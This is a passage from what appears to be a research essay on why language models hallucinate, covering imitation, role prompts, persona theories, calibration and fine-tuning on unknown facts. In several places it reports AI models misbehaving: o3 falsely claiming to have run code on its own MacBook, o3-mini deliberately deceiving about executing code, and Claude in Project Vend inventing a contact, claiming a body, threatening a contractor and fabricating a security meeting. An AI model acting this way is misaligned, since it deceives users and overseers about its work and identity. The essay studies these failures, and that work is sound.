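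The model makes these errors because it gives an answer before working it out, not because it lacks facts. A person who begins with "no" has normally done the division already. The case resembles Gao's calculator example because the model copies the habits of someone who has worked out more than it has. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning before the answer, the errors on senators disappeared, and error rates fell to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights.

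The results fit the theory of self-delusion but don't establish it. Explanations in the training text usually support the answer they follow, so a model could learn to write supporting claims without inferring anything about the speaker. The overall accuracy, 40% for ChatGPT and 17% for GPT-4, is also hard to interpret. Every number in the prime set was prime, and the correct answer to every question about senators and flights was no, so a model that tended to give the same answer could score very badly.

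*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured how often one unsupported claim follows another in long factual answers. In the smallest of the Qwen3 models compared, with 0.6 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported if the claim before it was unsupported. In the largest, with 8 billion, it was 1.71 times as likely. After a supported claim, the next was unsupported 29% of the time in the largest model and 74% in the smallest. Difficult topics alone could produce runs of errors, but the pattern also held among answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims. The models' uncertainty about the next token rose sharply at the first unsupported claim and fell by half within one token. Chakrabarti attributes the fall to fluency, because the next few words of a sentence are easy to predict whether or not the sentence is true.

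### Fine-tuning as a function over stored knowledge

Gao's formula describes a model that has finished learning to imitate. It doesn't explain what a model learns from a few thousand example answers and applies to new questions. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, addressed this in a lecture at Berkeley on 19 April 2023. Berkeley News covered the lecture in *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*.

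According to The Decoder, Schulman pictured what a network learns in pretraining as a graph of linked facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that operates on this graph and outputs tokens. In one training example, the question might be what genre Star Wars is, and the answer "sci-fi". If the graph already contains that fact, the function learns to report stored facts. In another, the question might be what the spin-off film about Han Solo is called, and the answer "Solo". If the graph doesn't contain the film, the function fits this example better by supplying a plausible title than by reporting only stored facts, so training pushes the network towards guessing even though the answer in the example is correct.

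The people who write example answers can't easily avoid this, because they don't know what the graph contains. Schulman expected the same problem when one model learns from another's answers. A small network trained on ChatGPT's output, as in the Alpaca project, would learn to follow instructions and also to hallucinate more.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restated the argument that month and narrowed it to questions that the model has to answer from its own knowledge. This excludes creative writing and requests that the model can meet from a supplied text, such as summaries. If the model lacks the answer to a training question, it can memorise that question and its answer, which is harmless but of little use, since developers want behaviour that carries over to new questions. Or it can generalise, as developers want, but then it learns the habit of making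 things up. Goldberg adds that a model which copies another model's answers may also learn to abstain on questions it could have answered, because the two know different facts.

Readers raised two objections below the post. One cited OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, an early assistant, in which models trained with supervised fine-tuning hallucinated less than both base models and models trained with reinforcement learning. But that comparison counted made-up content in tasks where the answer should come from a supplied text, and Goldberg's argument doesn't cover those tasks.

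The second objection is that fine-tuning may add "Solo" to the graph, as pretraining would, because it usually changes weights throughout the network. The reader took for granted that pretraining doesn't teach a model to make things up. Adding the fact to the graph is Goldberg's case of memorising. The assumption about pretraining is doubtful, because while learning facts in pretraining, Zucchet and colleagues' small model became overconfident about people it hadn't seen. Experiments on answers that the model doesn't know are needed to measure how much fine-tuning adds to the graph and how much it teaches guessing.

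### What perfect imitation predicts

Like the calibrated base model, a perfect imitator spreads its probability over the possible dates, draws one, and states it without hedging. The word "miscalibrated" in Gao's title therefore applies to the model's wording but not to its probabilities.

*PAST* (2026) includes an extreme case, shown here with ten bits. A string counts as correct if all its bits are the same. A teacher receives a secret random bit and writes it ten times, so it always succeeds. A student writes random bits and succeeds on average once in 512 attempts. The teacher then marks the student's strings, showing at each position which bit it would have written. Averaged over the secret bit, this advice is half 0 and half 1, which matches what the student already does, so the training changes nothing. If the student instead copied strings that the teacher had written, it would choose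 the first bit at random, the only point where its uncertainty would be visible, and then repeat that bit with certainty, because in those strings the first bit reveals the rest.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give a reason to expect such spread in real models. Their argument resembles Kalai and colleagues' argument for a small calibration gap. If moving probability away from overconfident answers would lower the loss, training should already have done so. This reasoning applies to any training that maximises the likelihood of text, including supervised fine-tuning, but not to reinforcement learning. To test it, the researchers sampled 50 responses to each question and measured the model's confidence as the share that agreed with the most common answer. Among three versions of Mistral-7B, the base model and a version with supervised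 fine-tuning were both better calibrated than a version trained further on preferences between pairs of responses.

This is only one family of models, and the theory predicts calibration only on questions like those in the training data. Even so, calibration limits what the imitation argument can explain. If an assistant gives 95% of its probability to one invented date, copying informed speakers explains why the sentence sounds confident, but not why the probability is so high. The high probability needs another cause, such as the overconfidence that Zucchet and colleagues found in pretraining, or training on preferences and rewards.

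Some recent training methods imitate in a different way, which is another possible cause. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews on-policy self-distillation, in which a model (the student) writes a response and a copy of it (the teacher) scores each token after seeing the solution. The teacher is better informed than the student but no more capable, which is the difference Gao describes. Developers can choose between two measures of the distance from teacher to student. Suppose the right date is A in 60% of cases and B in 40%, the student can't tell which, and the teacher gives the right date a probability of 99%. If training minimises forward KL divergence, the measure used in ordinary likelihood training, the student ends up at the average, with about 60% on A. If it minimises reverse KL divergence, which heavily penalises the student for putting probability where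 the teacher puts almost none, the student ends up with 71% on A, so imitation alone has made it overconfident.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, trained models in this second way and had them state a confidence after each answer. On science questions, Qwen3-8B's average stated confidence rose from 90% to 97%, while its accuracy rose from 31% to 49%. The gap between them shrank from 59 to 48 points, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that such training worsens overconfidence. A different measure supports the claim better. On tasks that involved software tools, the model copied the certainty of a speaker who had seen the solution, and its stated confidence averaged 99.6% after training. Nearly all answers now came with the same figure, so when the researchers paired right answers with wrong ones, the right answer had the higher stated confidence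 in only 8.5% of pairs, down from 39.6%.

The clearest evidence that wording depends on the speaker's information comes from mathematics. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 problems, with and without a worked solution in the prompt. Its responses contained an average of 182.5 words that mark doubt, such as "wait" and "maybe", without the solution and 8.8 with it. The responses were also much shorter with the solution, but the rate of these words still fell from about 14 per thousand tokens to about 5.

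The researchers then fine-tuned copies of the model on 800 correct responses, written either without help or with the solution in view. The score on AIME24, a set of competition problems, fell from 55% to 51% after training on the unaided responses and to 20% after training on the others. The same model had written both sets, but when it wrote with the solution in view, it had information that the trained model wouldn't have. The loss of doubt may not fully explain the larger drop, since shorter responses also leave less room for working.

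### Abstaining on the model's own uncertainty

The imitator in these examples fails because the right response depends on information it doesn't have, but it may have access to its own uncertainty. Schulman thought that models can estimate whether they know the answer, at least for simple questions. Nakkiran and colleagues tested something close to this on maths word problems. They added small trainable components to Qwen2.5 base models and trained them to predict the distribution of the model's answers from the question alone. The more accurate these predictions were, the better calibrated the model was.

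Suppose the example answer is "I don't know" for exactly those questions on which the model's own answers vary from one sample to the next. The response then depends only on information inside the network, so the model can learn it by imitation. In the example with 100 questions, the model would learn to give 50 right answers and 50 abstentions. It would lose its 4 lucky guesses and avoid 36 errors.

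Zhang, Peng and colleagues tried this with stated confidence instead of abstention. During training, they replaced the teacher's near-certain figure with the student's own success rate. On the tool tasks, Qwen3-8B's average stated confidence was then 70%, within a point of its accuracy, which was slightly higher than with the usual method. On science questions the model became underconfident, with a stated confidence of 38% and an accuracy of 50%. A model can therefore learn to express doubt by imitation if the examples reflect its own record.

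Such examples are hard to write by hand. Annotators can mark the questions they can't answer, but a model that copies them learns the limits of their knowledge, not its own. They could also follow a general rule, such as never answering questions about people, but Goldberg calls this a very weak proxy for abstaining when the answer is unknown. To do better, developers have to test what the model knows before they write the examples, or score the answers it produces, which is why Schulman and Goldberg both turned to reinforcement learning.

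## Playing the assistant or the expert

A role prompt changes whom a model imitates without changing its weights or the facts stored in them. If imitating a knowledgeable speaker causes hallucination, then prompting a model to play one should by itself make it invent more birthdays.

### Fourteen sample conversations

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), researchers at Anthropic used a prompt to make base models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters act as an assistant. Two of them wrote fourteen fictional conversations, totaling 4,600 words, in which the assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. The researchers placed these conversations before the user's first message and let the models continue the text.

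The models inferred more about the assistant character than the conversations in the prompt showed. The assistant never refuses a dangerous request in those conversations, but the models often avoided harmful behaviour anyway, as a decent person would. They could have generalised from the character's knowledge in the same way, since fourteen accurate replies in a row suggest that the fifteenth will be accurate too.

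Askell and colleagues tested truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, designed so that larger models would do worse. They used a version that checks which of several set answers the model gives the highest probability, rather than having it write its own. The prompt slightly improved the largest models' scores, and with it larger models seemed to do better than smaller ones.

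For this test, the researchers had first trained the prompt into the weights, a method they call context distillation. They fix the prompt $C$ and train a copy of the model, $p_\theta$, to predict ordinary text $X$ without the prompt as the original model $p_0$ predicts it with the prompt:

$$L(\theta) = D_{KL}\bigl(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\bigr)$$

So the weights did change, though only to reproduce the effect of the role.

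The result counts against a simple version of the hypothesis, in which playing an assistant always makes a model less truthful. It provides little evidence about cases where the model lacks a fact. A model that has read both that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis and that it doesn't can choose the right answer by playing a careful speaker, but no role can give it Kalai's birthday if it hasn't learned the date. The role may not have been the most useful part of the prompt either, because a prompt made of TruthfulQA examples raised the scores much more.

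Askell and colleagues also wrote roughly fifty comparisons to test honesty, each with a better and a worse response. Their models scored higher on these than on the comparisons for helpfulness or harmlessness. They found this "a bit ironic", because the same models made things up when people talked to them as assistants, though they didn't count how often. When they had people compare models in conversation, they left out base models with no prompt, which would rarely have kept to the dialogue format. The paper therefore reports that base models made things up in the assistant role, but it gives no rate for the same models outside that role.

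The researchers did foresee one way the role could mislead. A model that copies honest-sounding people might imply that it can book a flight, because those people can.

### Selecting a character or filling one in

Marks and colleagues turn this kind of observation into a general theory, the persona selection model. During pretraining, a network learns to write many characters, including real people, fictional ones and machines. Assistant training then selects and refines one of them. On this view, that character's traits explain much of what a chatbot does, although Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the explanation is.

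In one cited experiment, a model that researchers had trained to use archaic names for birds incorrectly gave the number of US states as 38. The bird names had nothing to do with the number of states, but a person who uses them probably lives in the nineteenth century, when 38 was correct for a time. The network had very likely learned the modern number as well, so the training seems to have changed which character was speaking rather than what the network had stored.

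Under this theory, confident examples suggest a well-informed speaker, but an example's effect on invented facts should also depend on what the user asked for. Marks and colleagues describe experiments in which a model trained on insecure code expressed a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code, because supplying it then suggested obedience rather than malice. By the same reasoning, an example in which the Assistant guesses a birthday should encourage less bluffing if the user has asked for a guess.

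If developers train a model to deny knowing its hidden instructions when it can see them, the theory predicts that the model will take on a character more willing to lie. Training a model to answer "I don't know" to questions it can answer might have a similar effect.

*the void* (nostalgebraist, 2025), an essay published eight months earlier, starts from the same picture but emphasises how little information the network has about the assistant. Jan summarises the argument in *Jan's Shortform*. When developers first had a network predict the words of a helpful AI assistant, the training text contained no such assistant. The role prompt and later training only lightly constrained the character, which became more detailed as text about chatbots entered the training data of later models.

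A reader of *the void* compares the network's task to co-writing a dialogue and writing the lines of a "xyzzy". The writer knows which planet xyzzys come from, its climate and some things they commonly say. These facts don't determine how a xyzzy would answer a question about its favourite video games, so the writer makes something up and builds on it.

These two accounts explain an invented birthday differently. If assistant training has selected a character who knows such things, the model invents a date because that character would know it, and changing this behavior would take strong evidence of a different character. If the character is underspecified, it is undetermined whether the Assistant knows the date, and a sentence or two in the prompt might be enough to determine it either way. The difference shrinks if networks fill gaps with stereotypes. According to *Alignment fine-tuning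 is character writing*, a base model given a vague persona falls back on crude stereotypes, while the full text of a story let a model play its main character well in situations far from the plot. The stereotypical expert has an answer, so a vaguely described expert may bluff as readily as one explicitly written to be confident.

Text about earlier chatbots may also fill the gaps, and much of it describes chatbots that make things up. Marks and colleagues cite Tice and colleagues (2026), who found that adding descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to pretraining text made the resulting assistant behave worse, while adding descriptions of well-behaved systems made it behave better. If stories about chatbots inventing court cases have a similar effect, some models may hallucinate partly because their training text describes chatbots that do.

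Readers of *the void* objected that reinforcement learning may shape behaviour much more than any gap in the character. One suggested training a base model on the writings of one real person, whose character is fully specified, to see whether the oddities of chatbots disappear. nostalgebraist, who wrote the essay, had once fine-tuned a similar bot on their own blog, but doesn't consider it a clean experiment. Its earliest versions also ran on GPT-2 models, which are very weak by today's standards.

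Marks and colleagues attribute some errors to the network that writes the character rather than to the character itself. Suppose a character in a story says water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, may not have known better, or may have used the number for some other purpose, such as a coded message. When a chatbot miscounts the Rs in "strawberry", Marks and colleagues think the second explanation is likely, meaning that the network writes the Assistant as competent but can't count the letters.

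When a language model invents a person's birthday, it has not stored the date, but it could either guess or admit that it doesn't know. The character it is playing can affect which it does. Evidence that the role causes hallucination therefore has to show that the role changes how often the model admits ignorance, or how often it gets wrong a fact that it has stored.

The two causes are not always easy to tell apart. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, its written reasoning reached the right conclusion, but the model began its reply with "No" and called the equation incorrect before reversing itself. Marks and colleagues suspect that the network was combining two incompatible ideas of the Assistant, one as a knowledgeable speaker and the other as a speaker who answers "No" to simple yes-or-no sums, perhaps because they look like trick questions. A simple bias towards the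 word "No" would produce the same reply even if the network were not modelling a character, so the example gives their theory little support.

### Claims that no AI could truthfully make

Statements about having a body or owning a laptop are better evidence for a human model, because they are false of every AI system but ordinary for the people in the training text to make.

Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Marks and colleagues, found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro, outside the chat. It also said it had made mistakes at this computer, such as miscopying a number because it had wrapped onto a new line of the screen. Marks and colleagues attribute these claims to the human characters that the network learned in pretraining. A programmer who reports the output of code has usually run it on a computer, and may well mention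 which one.

Halstead and Westover offer a different explanation for similar behaviour in o3-mini, a smaller model of the same family. They asked it to work out the result of some code and insisted that it carry out the algorithm exactly as written. A model that can't do this may claim to have done it anyway. If the model answers without writing out its reasoning, it is hard to tell whether the false claim is hallucination, a wish to please the user or deception. o3-mini writes out its reasoning first, and Halstead and Westover report that this reasoning often reveals intentional deception. They suggest that the behaviour could result from deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about written policies before answering. They also list other hypotheses and propose experiments to tell them apart.

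Training rewards could produce false reports of work even if the model isn't playing a character. If a scorer checks only the final number, it won't penalize a made-up account of how the model got it, and if people prefer answers that sound checked, they will reward one. A gap in the transcript could also contribute. If a chat program deletes the model's reasoning after each answer and the user then asks how the model found the number, the model's input no longer contains the method. The model can either admit this or make up a method.

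None of these explanations rules out the others. Rewards and missing text can explain why o3 would claim to have checked its work, but not why it would mention a particular brand of laptop or a line that wrapped on its screen. The idea that the model is playing a human character explains those details much better, but it doesn't explain as well why the model needed a cover story.

The second case comes from Anthropic's *Project Vend*, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, Claude reported a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, the firm that did the shop's physical work. Nobody called Sarah worked there. When an Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claude threatened to find another firm to do the work. It also said it had visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home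 of the Simpsons, to sign the original contract. The next morning it promised to deliver products to customers in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claude tried to send a series of emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then described a meeting with that team that never took place. According to the notes, Claude learned there that someone had modified it, as an April Fool's joke, to believe it was a person. After giving the staff this explanation, it went back to running the shop and stopped claiming to be human.

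The role prompt contributed to this. It made Claude "the owner of a vending machine" with a home office, and shop owners do sometimes deliver goods. But the same prompt also described Claude as "a digital agent" and assigned physical tasks to people at Andon Labs. Claude still played a human owner, at least for a day.

A human character alone does not easily explain the order of events. Claude invented Sarah and a conversation with her before it claimed to have a body, and an AI shopkeeper could truthfully have had such a conversation. At some point during the project, Claude also told customers to send payments to an account that it had made up. This mistake resembles the invented birthday, because a shop owner would know which account to use, and the network made up the details that the role called for. The escalation from Sarah to the blazer also fits Ortega and colleagues' idea of self-delusion,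 because each invented event became part of the text Claude was continuing.

Anthropic says it doesn't understand what triggered the episode. It notes that parts of the set-up were deceptive, since the prompt told Claude it was using email when it was using Slack. There was also only one run, with no comparison shop whose prompt left out the word "owner". The case shows that a model can draw its claims from human lives, but not how much the role prompt contributed.

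### What roles do to accuracy

Experiments with many questions can measure that contribution, at least for facts the model has. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) extended the earlier study in which Llama-3.1-8B replaced Greenland's polar bear with an Arctic fox. They again kept the questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six, then repeated them after four kinds of prompt. "Realistic" prompts resemble ordinary requests; one begins "You are a knowledgeable assistant" and forbids speculation. "Truthful" prompts demand accuracy. "Persona" prompts introduce a character. The last kind contains deliberate spelling mistakes and describes two students, Alice and Bob, who only need to pass a hard test and can gain by guessing.

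The table gives the share of known answers that the models then got wrong, averaged over three base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. TriviaQA and Natural Questions are standard collections of factual questions.

| Kind of prompt | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 4.6% | 8.9% |
| Truthful | 4.7% | 9.9% |
| Persona | 4.9% | 11.4% |
| Alice and Bob | 5.6% | 11.7% |

On average, persona prompts caused 0.2 points more errors than truthful prompts on one collection and 1.4 points more on the other. This effect is small and may have little to do with the role given to the model, since the character in one of the persona prompts is a hesitant user who asks for help with "these really tough questions". The prompt that gives the model the role of a knowledgeable assistant is in the group with the fewest errors, although this may be because it also bans speculation.

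It is also hard to tell from the absolute figures how many errors the prompts caused. The researchers showed the models three sample questions with answers when testing what they knew, but only one when testing the prompts, and that change may have caused some of the errors. They also counted any answer other than the expected one as a hallucination, which would include an admission of ignorance.

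Different prompts changed which facts a model got wrong. For any two kinds of prompt, only 29% to 47% of the questions missed under at least one were missed under both. But the errors looked similar inside the network. Simhi and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the network's internal activations, to tell right answers from wrong ones under one kind of prompt. It did almost as well under the others, with a difference of less than five percentage points. If playing a character caused errors through a separate mechanism, a probe trained on other prompts should have been worse at detecting them.

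Playing an expert might matter more than playing a general assistant, because a cardiologist is expected to know more. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o mini 1,140 open-ended questions across the fields of 38 kinds of expert. They compared a neutral instruction with a short role, such as "You are an experienced cardiologist", and with two methods that automatically chose a fuller role prompt to suit the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the responses from one to five without being shown which prompt had produced them.

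Accuracy averaged 4.054 with the neutral instruction and 4.052 with the short role. The fuller role prompts scored slightly lower, at 3.986 and 4.005. The judge's score for depth of expertise rose from 3.638 to between 3.823 and 3.923, while clarity fell from 4.896 to between 4.514 and 4.716. Giving the model an expert role made it sound more expert but barely changed its accuracy, much as Gao's argument would suggest. Xiao and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Zheng and colleagues, in which personas did not reliably improve answers to factual questions.

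Among other things, the expert roles added caution. Responses to the fuller role prompts were longer and often contained extra caveats, and the judge rated them safer than the neutral ones. A doctor who tells a patient to have chest pain examined is behaving like an expert, so a model that imitates doctors will learn some hedging from them. That hedging may not extend to questions about birthdays, because a doctor's caveats concern the patient's condition rather than the doctor's own memory.

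The study doesn't rule out the hypothesis, for three reasons. The judge scored overall accuracy and didn't count false claims, so a longer response may contain more of them and still get the same score. Many of the questions have textbook answers, such as how raising interest rates brings down inflation, so a model rarely has to choose between inventing an answer and abstaining. GPT-4o mini had also already been through assistant training, so the neutral condition compares the expert with the Assistant, not with a model that has no role.

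### What changes inside the network

When a model plays a character who holds false beliefs, the network may keep its own record of what is true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) looked for such a record in two assistant-trained models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B. The models played ten historical figures, including Darwin, and five general types from past eras. For each character, the researchers wrote 120 false statements that the character would have believed, such as the claim that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. They matched these with 120 false statements on the same topics, which the character would have rejected.

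They then trained probes on 800 true and 800 false statements and scaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. With a role prompt alone, Llama adopted the character's identity every time, but the probe scores changed little. Fine-tuning on 300 answers in character raised the scores for the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. When a follow-up question mentioned that many experts disagreed, the fine-tuned model stood by these beliefs 14% of the time.

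More intensive training had a larger effect. A method that also trains a model to describe itself in character moved the false beliefs by 0.124, and the model defended them 62% of the time. The largest shift, 0.28, was on false statements about historical atrocities, after fine-tuning that makes a model broadly malicious. The role prompts had some effect, since falsehoods that a character would have believed scored closer to "true" than the matched ones. But the models mostly said what Darwin would have said while still representing it as false.

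If the Assistant works like Darwin, a model might state an invented date while its activations still mark the date as unsupported, and developers could use that signal to make the model abstain. An important weakness of this comparison is that Darwin's beliefs contradict facts the model has stored, whereas nothing in the network contradicts the claim that Kalai was born on 10 September. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that their probes may measure something related to truth, such as how coherent or likely a statement is, and an invented birthday is coherent. Their baseline was an assistant-trained model in its normal state, so the experiment can't show how the Assistant role itself affects the model's internal record of what is true.

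Researchers can also change activations instead of only reading them. Simhi and colleagues averaged the activations for correct answers, $F$, and for hallucinations, $H$, and added the difference to the network's activations $E$ while it answered:

$$E' = E + \alpha\,(F - H)$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. On TriviaQA, the push corrected between 13% and 21% of errors on facts the model had, and between 5% and 7% of errors on facts it lacked. The push can only help the network retrieve facts it already has.

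Persona vectors are directions of this kind that correspond to character traits. Marks and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues (2025) found them for evil, flattery and a propensity to hallucinate. Pushing a model's activations along one of these directions brings out the corresponding behaviour. Role prompts, examples in the prompt and training data can all shift a model along the same direction, so prompting and fine-tuning can change its tendency to invent facts through the same internal mechanism.

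This is the best internal evidence that hallucination can behave like a trait. But the name "persona vector" implies that the direction represents a kind of speaker. It might represent something simpler that doesn't require a character, such as a readiness to answer whether or not the network has retrieved anything. The existence of the direction also doesn't show that an ordinary prompt for a helpful assistant pushes a model along it.

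Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction in models' activations, which they call the Assistant Axis, that separates the Assistant from other characters. The Assistant lies at one extreme, close to helpful human professionals. The same axis exists in the base models that the assistants were trained from, where it seems to represent such professionals. So assistant training didn't have to create the character from nothing, and a suitable prompt could bring out much of it in a base model.

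The axis gives the hypothesis mixed support. The roles nearest the Assistant are professionals, who usually know the answers to the questions people bring them, so a network that writes the Assistant as one of them would tend to sound informed. But pushing a model away from the Assistant seemed to make it stop identifying as an AI. False claims to a human life, like the ones about the laptop and the blazer, may therefore come from playing the Assistant too little rather than too much. Emotional conversations could also move a model away from its usual place on the axis, so how closely a chatbot plays the Assistant can change within one conversation.

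### The missing comparison

None of these experiments measured how often one base model invents facts with and without an assistant prompt. Askell and colleagues came closest, but they scored predetermined answers. Simhi and colleagues tested base models only on facts the models had learned, and Xiao and colleagues started with a trained assistant. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues later compared chat formats, but they studied confidence in multiple-choice answers rather than invented facts.

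The test would need a list of little-known people whose birthdays the base model can't produce even when the question is worded in many ways. The researchers would then ask for the dates in several kinds of document. One could be a page of questions and answers by nobody in particular, and another could be a conversation with a helpful, knowledgeable assistant. A third could be a conversation with an assistant that knows it is a language model with gaps in its knowledge. The researchers would mainly compare how often each kind of document led to a wrong date and how often it led to an admission of ignorance.

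The sample answers would have to be the same in every version. If the assistant in the prompt answers all fourteen sample questions while the plain page has no samples, any difference could come from the examples rather than the role. The researchers could also vary how many of the samples end in "I don't know", from none to half, to see whether the role still matters once the examples show that abstaining is normal.

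On the plain page, a base model may ignore the question and write another one instead. Askell and colleagues left unprompted models out of their conversations because of this problem. Counting those cases as abstentions would make the assistant look worse than it is. To avoid this, researchers could write the start of the answer in every version and compare the probability of a date with that of an admission of not knowing, or they could count only the cases in which the model attempts one or the other.

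If the knowledgeable assistant gave more wrong dates than the plain page with identical samples, the role alone would be a cause of hallucination. If those two gave equally many and only the assistant that knew its gaps gave fewer, base models would already guess as readily without a role as when playing an expert, and assigning a role would matter mainly as a way to stop them from guessing.

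## Training on answers the model does not know

Unlike a role prompt, supervised fine-tuning can affect both how readily a model answers and which facts it has stored. Gao, Schulman and Goldberg predicted that training a model on correct answers it doesn't know would teach it to guess. Damage to stored facts would also produce more false answers, so counting errors alone can't separate the two causes.

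### Sorting facts by what the model knows

To test the prediction, researchers have to find out which training answers are new to the model. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) reports such a test on Google's base model PaLM 2-S. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues took their questions from EntityQuestions, a collection of short factual questions built from the Wikidata database. They put each question to the model under ten prompts, each with four randomly chosen sample questions and answers of the same kind. For each prompt they recorded the model's top answer and 16 random samples, for a total of 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four categories.

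| Category | How the base model answered | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Top answer right under every prompt | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| Maybe known | Top answer right under some prompts | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| Weakly known | Top answer never right, but some samples right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
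| Unknown | No answer right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The "unknown" label seems accurate, since none of the fine-tuned models in a later experiment got more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions right. But the base model already guessed at these questions before any fine-tuning. It placed Benedict in Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas.

### Slow learning, then lost facts

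Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, then tested them on questions that weren't in the training sets. The copies learned unknown examples more slowly than known ones. Test accuracy peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when the copies had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. If training stopped there, removing the unknown examples made almost no difference to test accuracy.

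The harm came later. After 50 passes the models could reproduce every training answer, and those with more unknown examples in their training sets did worse on the test. A simple equation fits the results well, with accuracy in per cent:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\mathrm{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\mathrm{unk}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the size of the training set, and $N_{\mathrm{kn}}$ and $N_{\mathrm{unk}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far. If half the set is unknown, a model that has learned all the known examples and none of the unknown ones should score 40.6%, and learning the unknown ones should lower its score to 36.4%. The measured scores for such a set were higher, at 43.0% and 38.8%, but both drops are 4.2 points.

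Many of the new errors were on facts the base model had known well. When the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on highly known test questions was 95.6% at the early stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes. When it contained only highly known facts, accuracy barely changed, from 98.7% to 98.4%. Schulman and Goldberg's argument concerns questions the model can't answer, so it doesn't quite predict this. Gekhman and colleagues nevertheless interpret the result as a learned habit of giving answers that aren't grounded in the model's knowledge. They point out that accuracy also fell on seven kinds of question that never appeared in training, so learning the locations of unfamiliar places can make the model wrong about who founded a company. A general habit would have this effect, but damage to the network's stored facts might too.

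They also tried replacing the answers to the unknown training questions with "I don't know", which comes close to the two-copy test of the imitation hypothesis. When half the training questions were unknown and training stopped early, the copy trained on the original answers got 43 of every 100 test questions right and 57 wrong. The relabelled copy got about 36 right and 22 wrong, and declined to answer 41. After 50 passes through the training data, the relabelled copy still got about 21 wrong, while the other copy's errors had risen to 61. Matching the training answers to the model's knowledge removed well over half the errors, but it also lost about seven right answers per hundred questions.

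### Errors that copy the training answers

If the answers attached to unfamiliar examples teach a model what to do on unfamiliar questions, then changing those answers should change its errors. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, give a precise reason to expect this. Suppose a training set contains a thousand obscure birthdays. Memorising each date is slow, but the model can reduce its loss much sooner by learning what sort of answer such questions get. The best single response to all of them is

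$$P_{\mathrm{unf}}(y) = \arg\min_{P(y)} \sum_{(x_i,\,s_i)\,\in\,D_{\mathrm{unf}}} \mathcal{L}\bigl(P(y),\, s_i\bigr)$$

where $D_{\mathrm{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar examples, $s_i$ is the target answer or reward for question $x_i$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss. The distribution $P_{\mathrm{unf}}$ is the same for every question, so Kang and colleagues call it a blind guess. In supervised fine-tuning it simply gives each answer its frequency among the unfamiliar examples. If those examples all end in dates, the blind guess is a date, and if they all end in "I don't know", so does the blind guess.

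They tested this by fine-tuning copies of Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. In the first copy's training set, the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while in the second's they were half B and half C. Both copies favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first copy's predictions moved towards equal probabilities for all four letters. The second's moved towards half B and half C, even when the right answer was A or D, so that preference could not have come from the questions.

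A second experiment used TriviaQA and allowed abstention. One copy of the model was trained on the true answer to every question. Another was trained to answer "I don't know" to the unfamiliar ones. A third was trained on equally many "I don't know" answers, but attached to questions at random. On unfamiliar test questions, the first copy mostly gave wrong answers, while the second mostly declined. The third declined about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones. To help much, examples of abstention therefore have to be attached to questions that this particular model can't answer. The result also implies that the network can, to some extent, distinguish unfamiliar questions from familiar ones, since otherwise it wouldn't matter which questions were labeled "I don't know".

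The same rule held in reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, and set the score for abstaining at either −3 or 0. On a question with four options, a random guess earns −1.75 on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. On unfamiliar questions, the models guessed when abstaining scored −3 and abstained when it scored 0.

Reward models can hallucinate in the same way. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to output 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Half of the familiar training examples were correct and half were wrong. Models whose unfamiliar examples were all correct gave high scores to unfamiliar answers whether or not they were true, while models whose unfamiliar examples were all wrong gave low scores. A reward model that scores answers about unfamiliar subjects too highly will reward another model for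 inventing things about those subjects.

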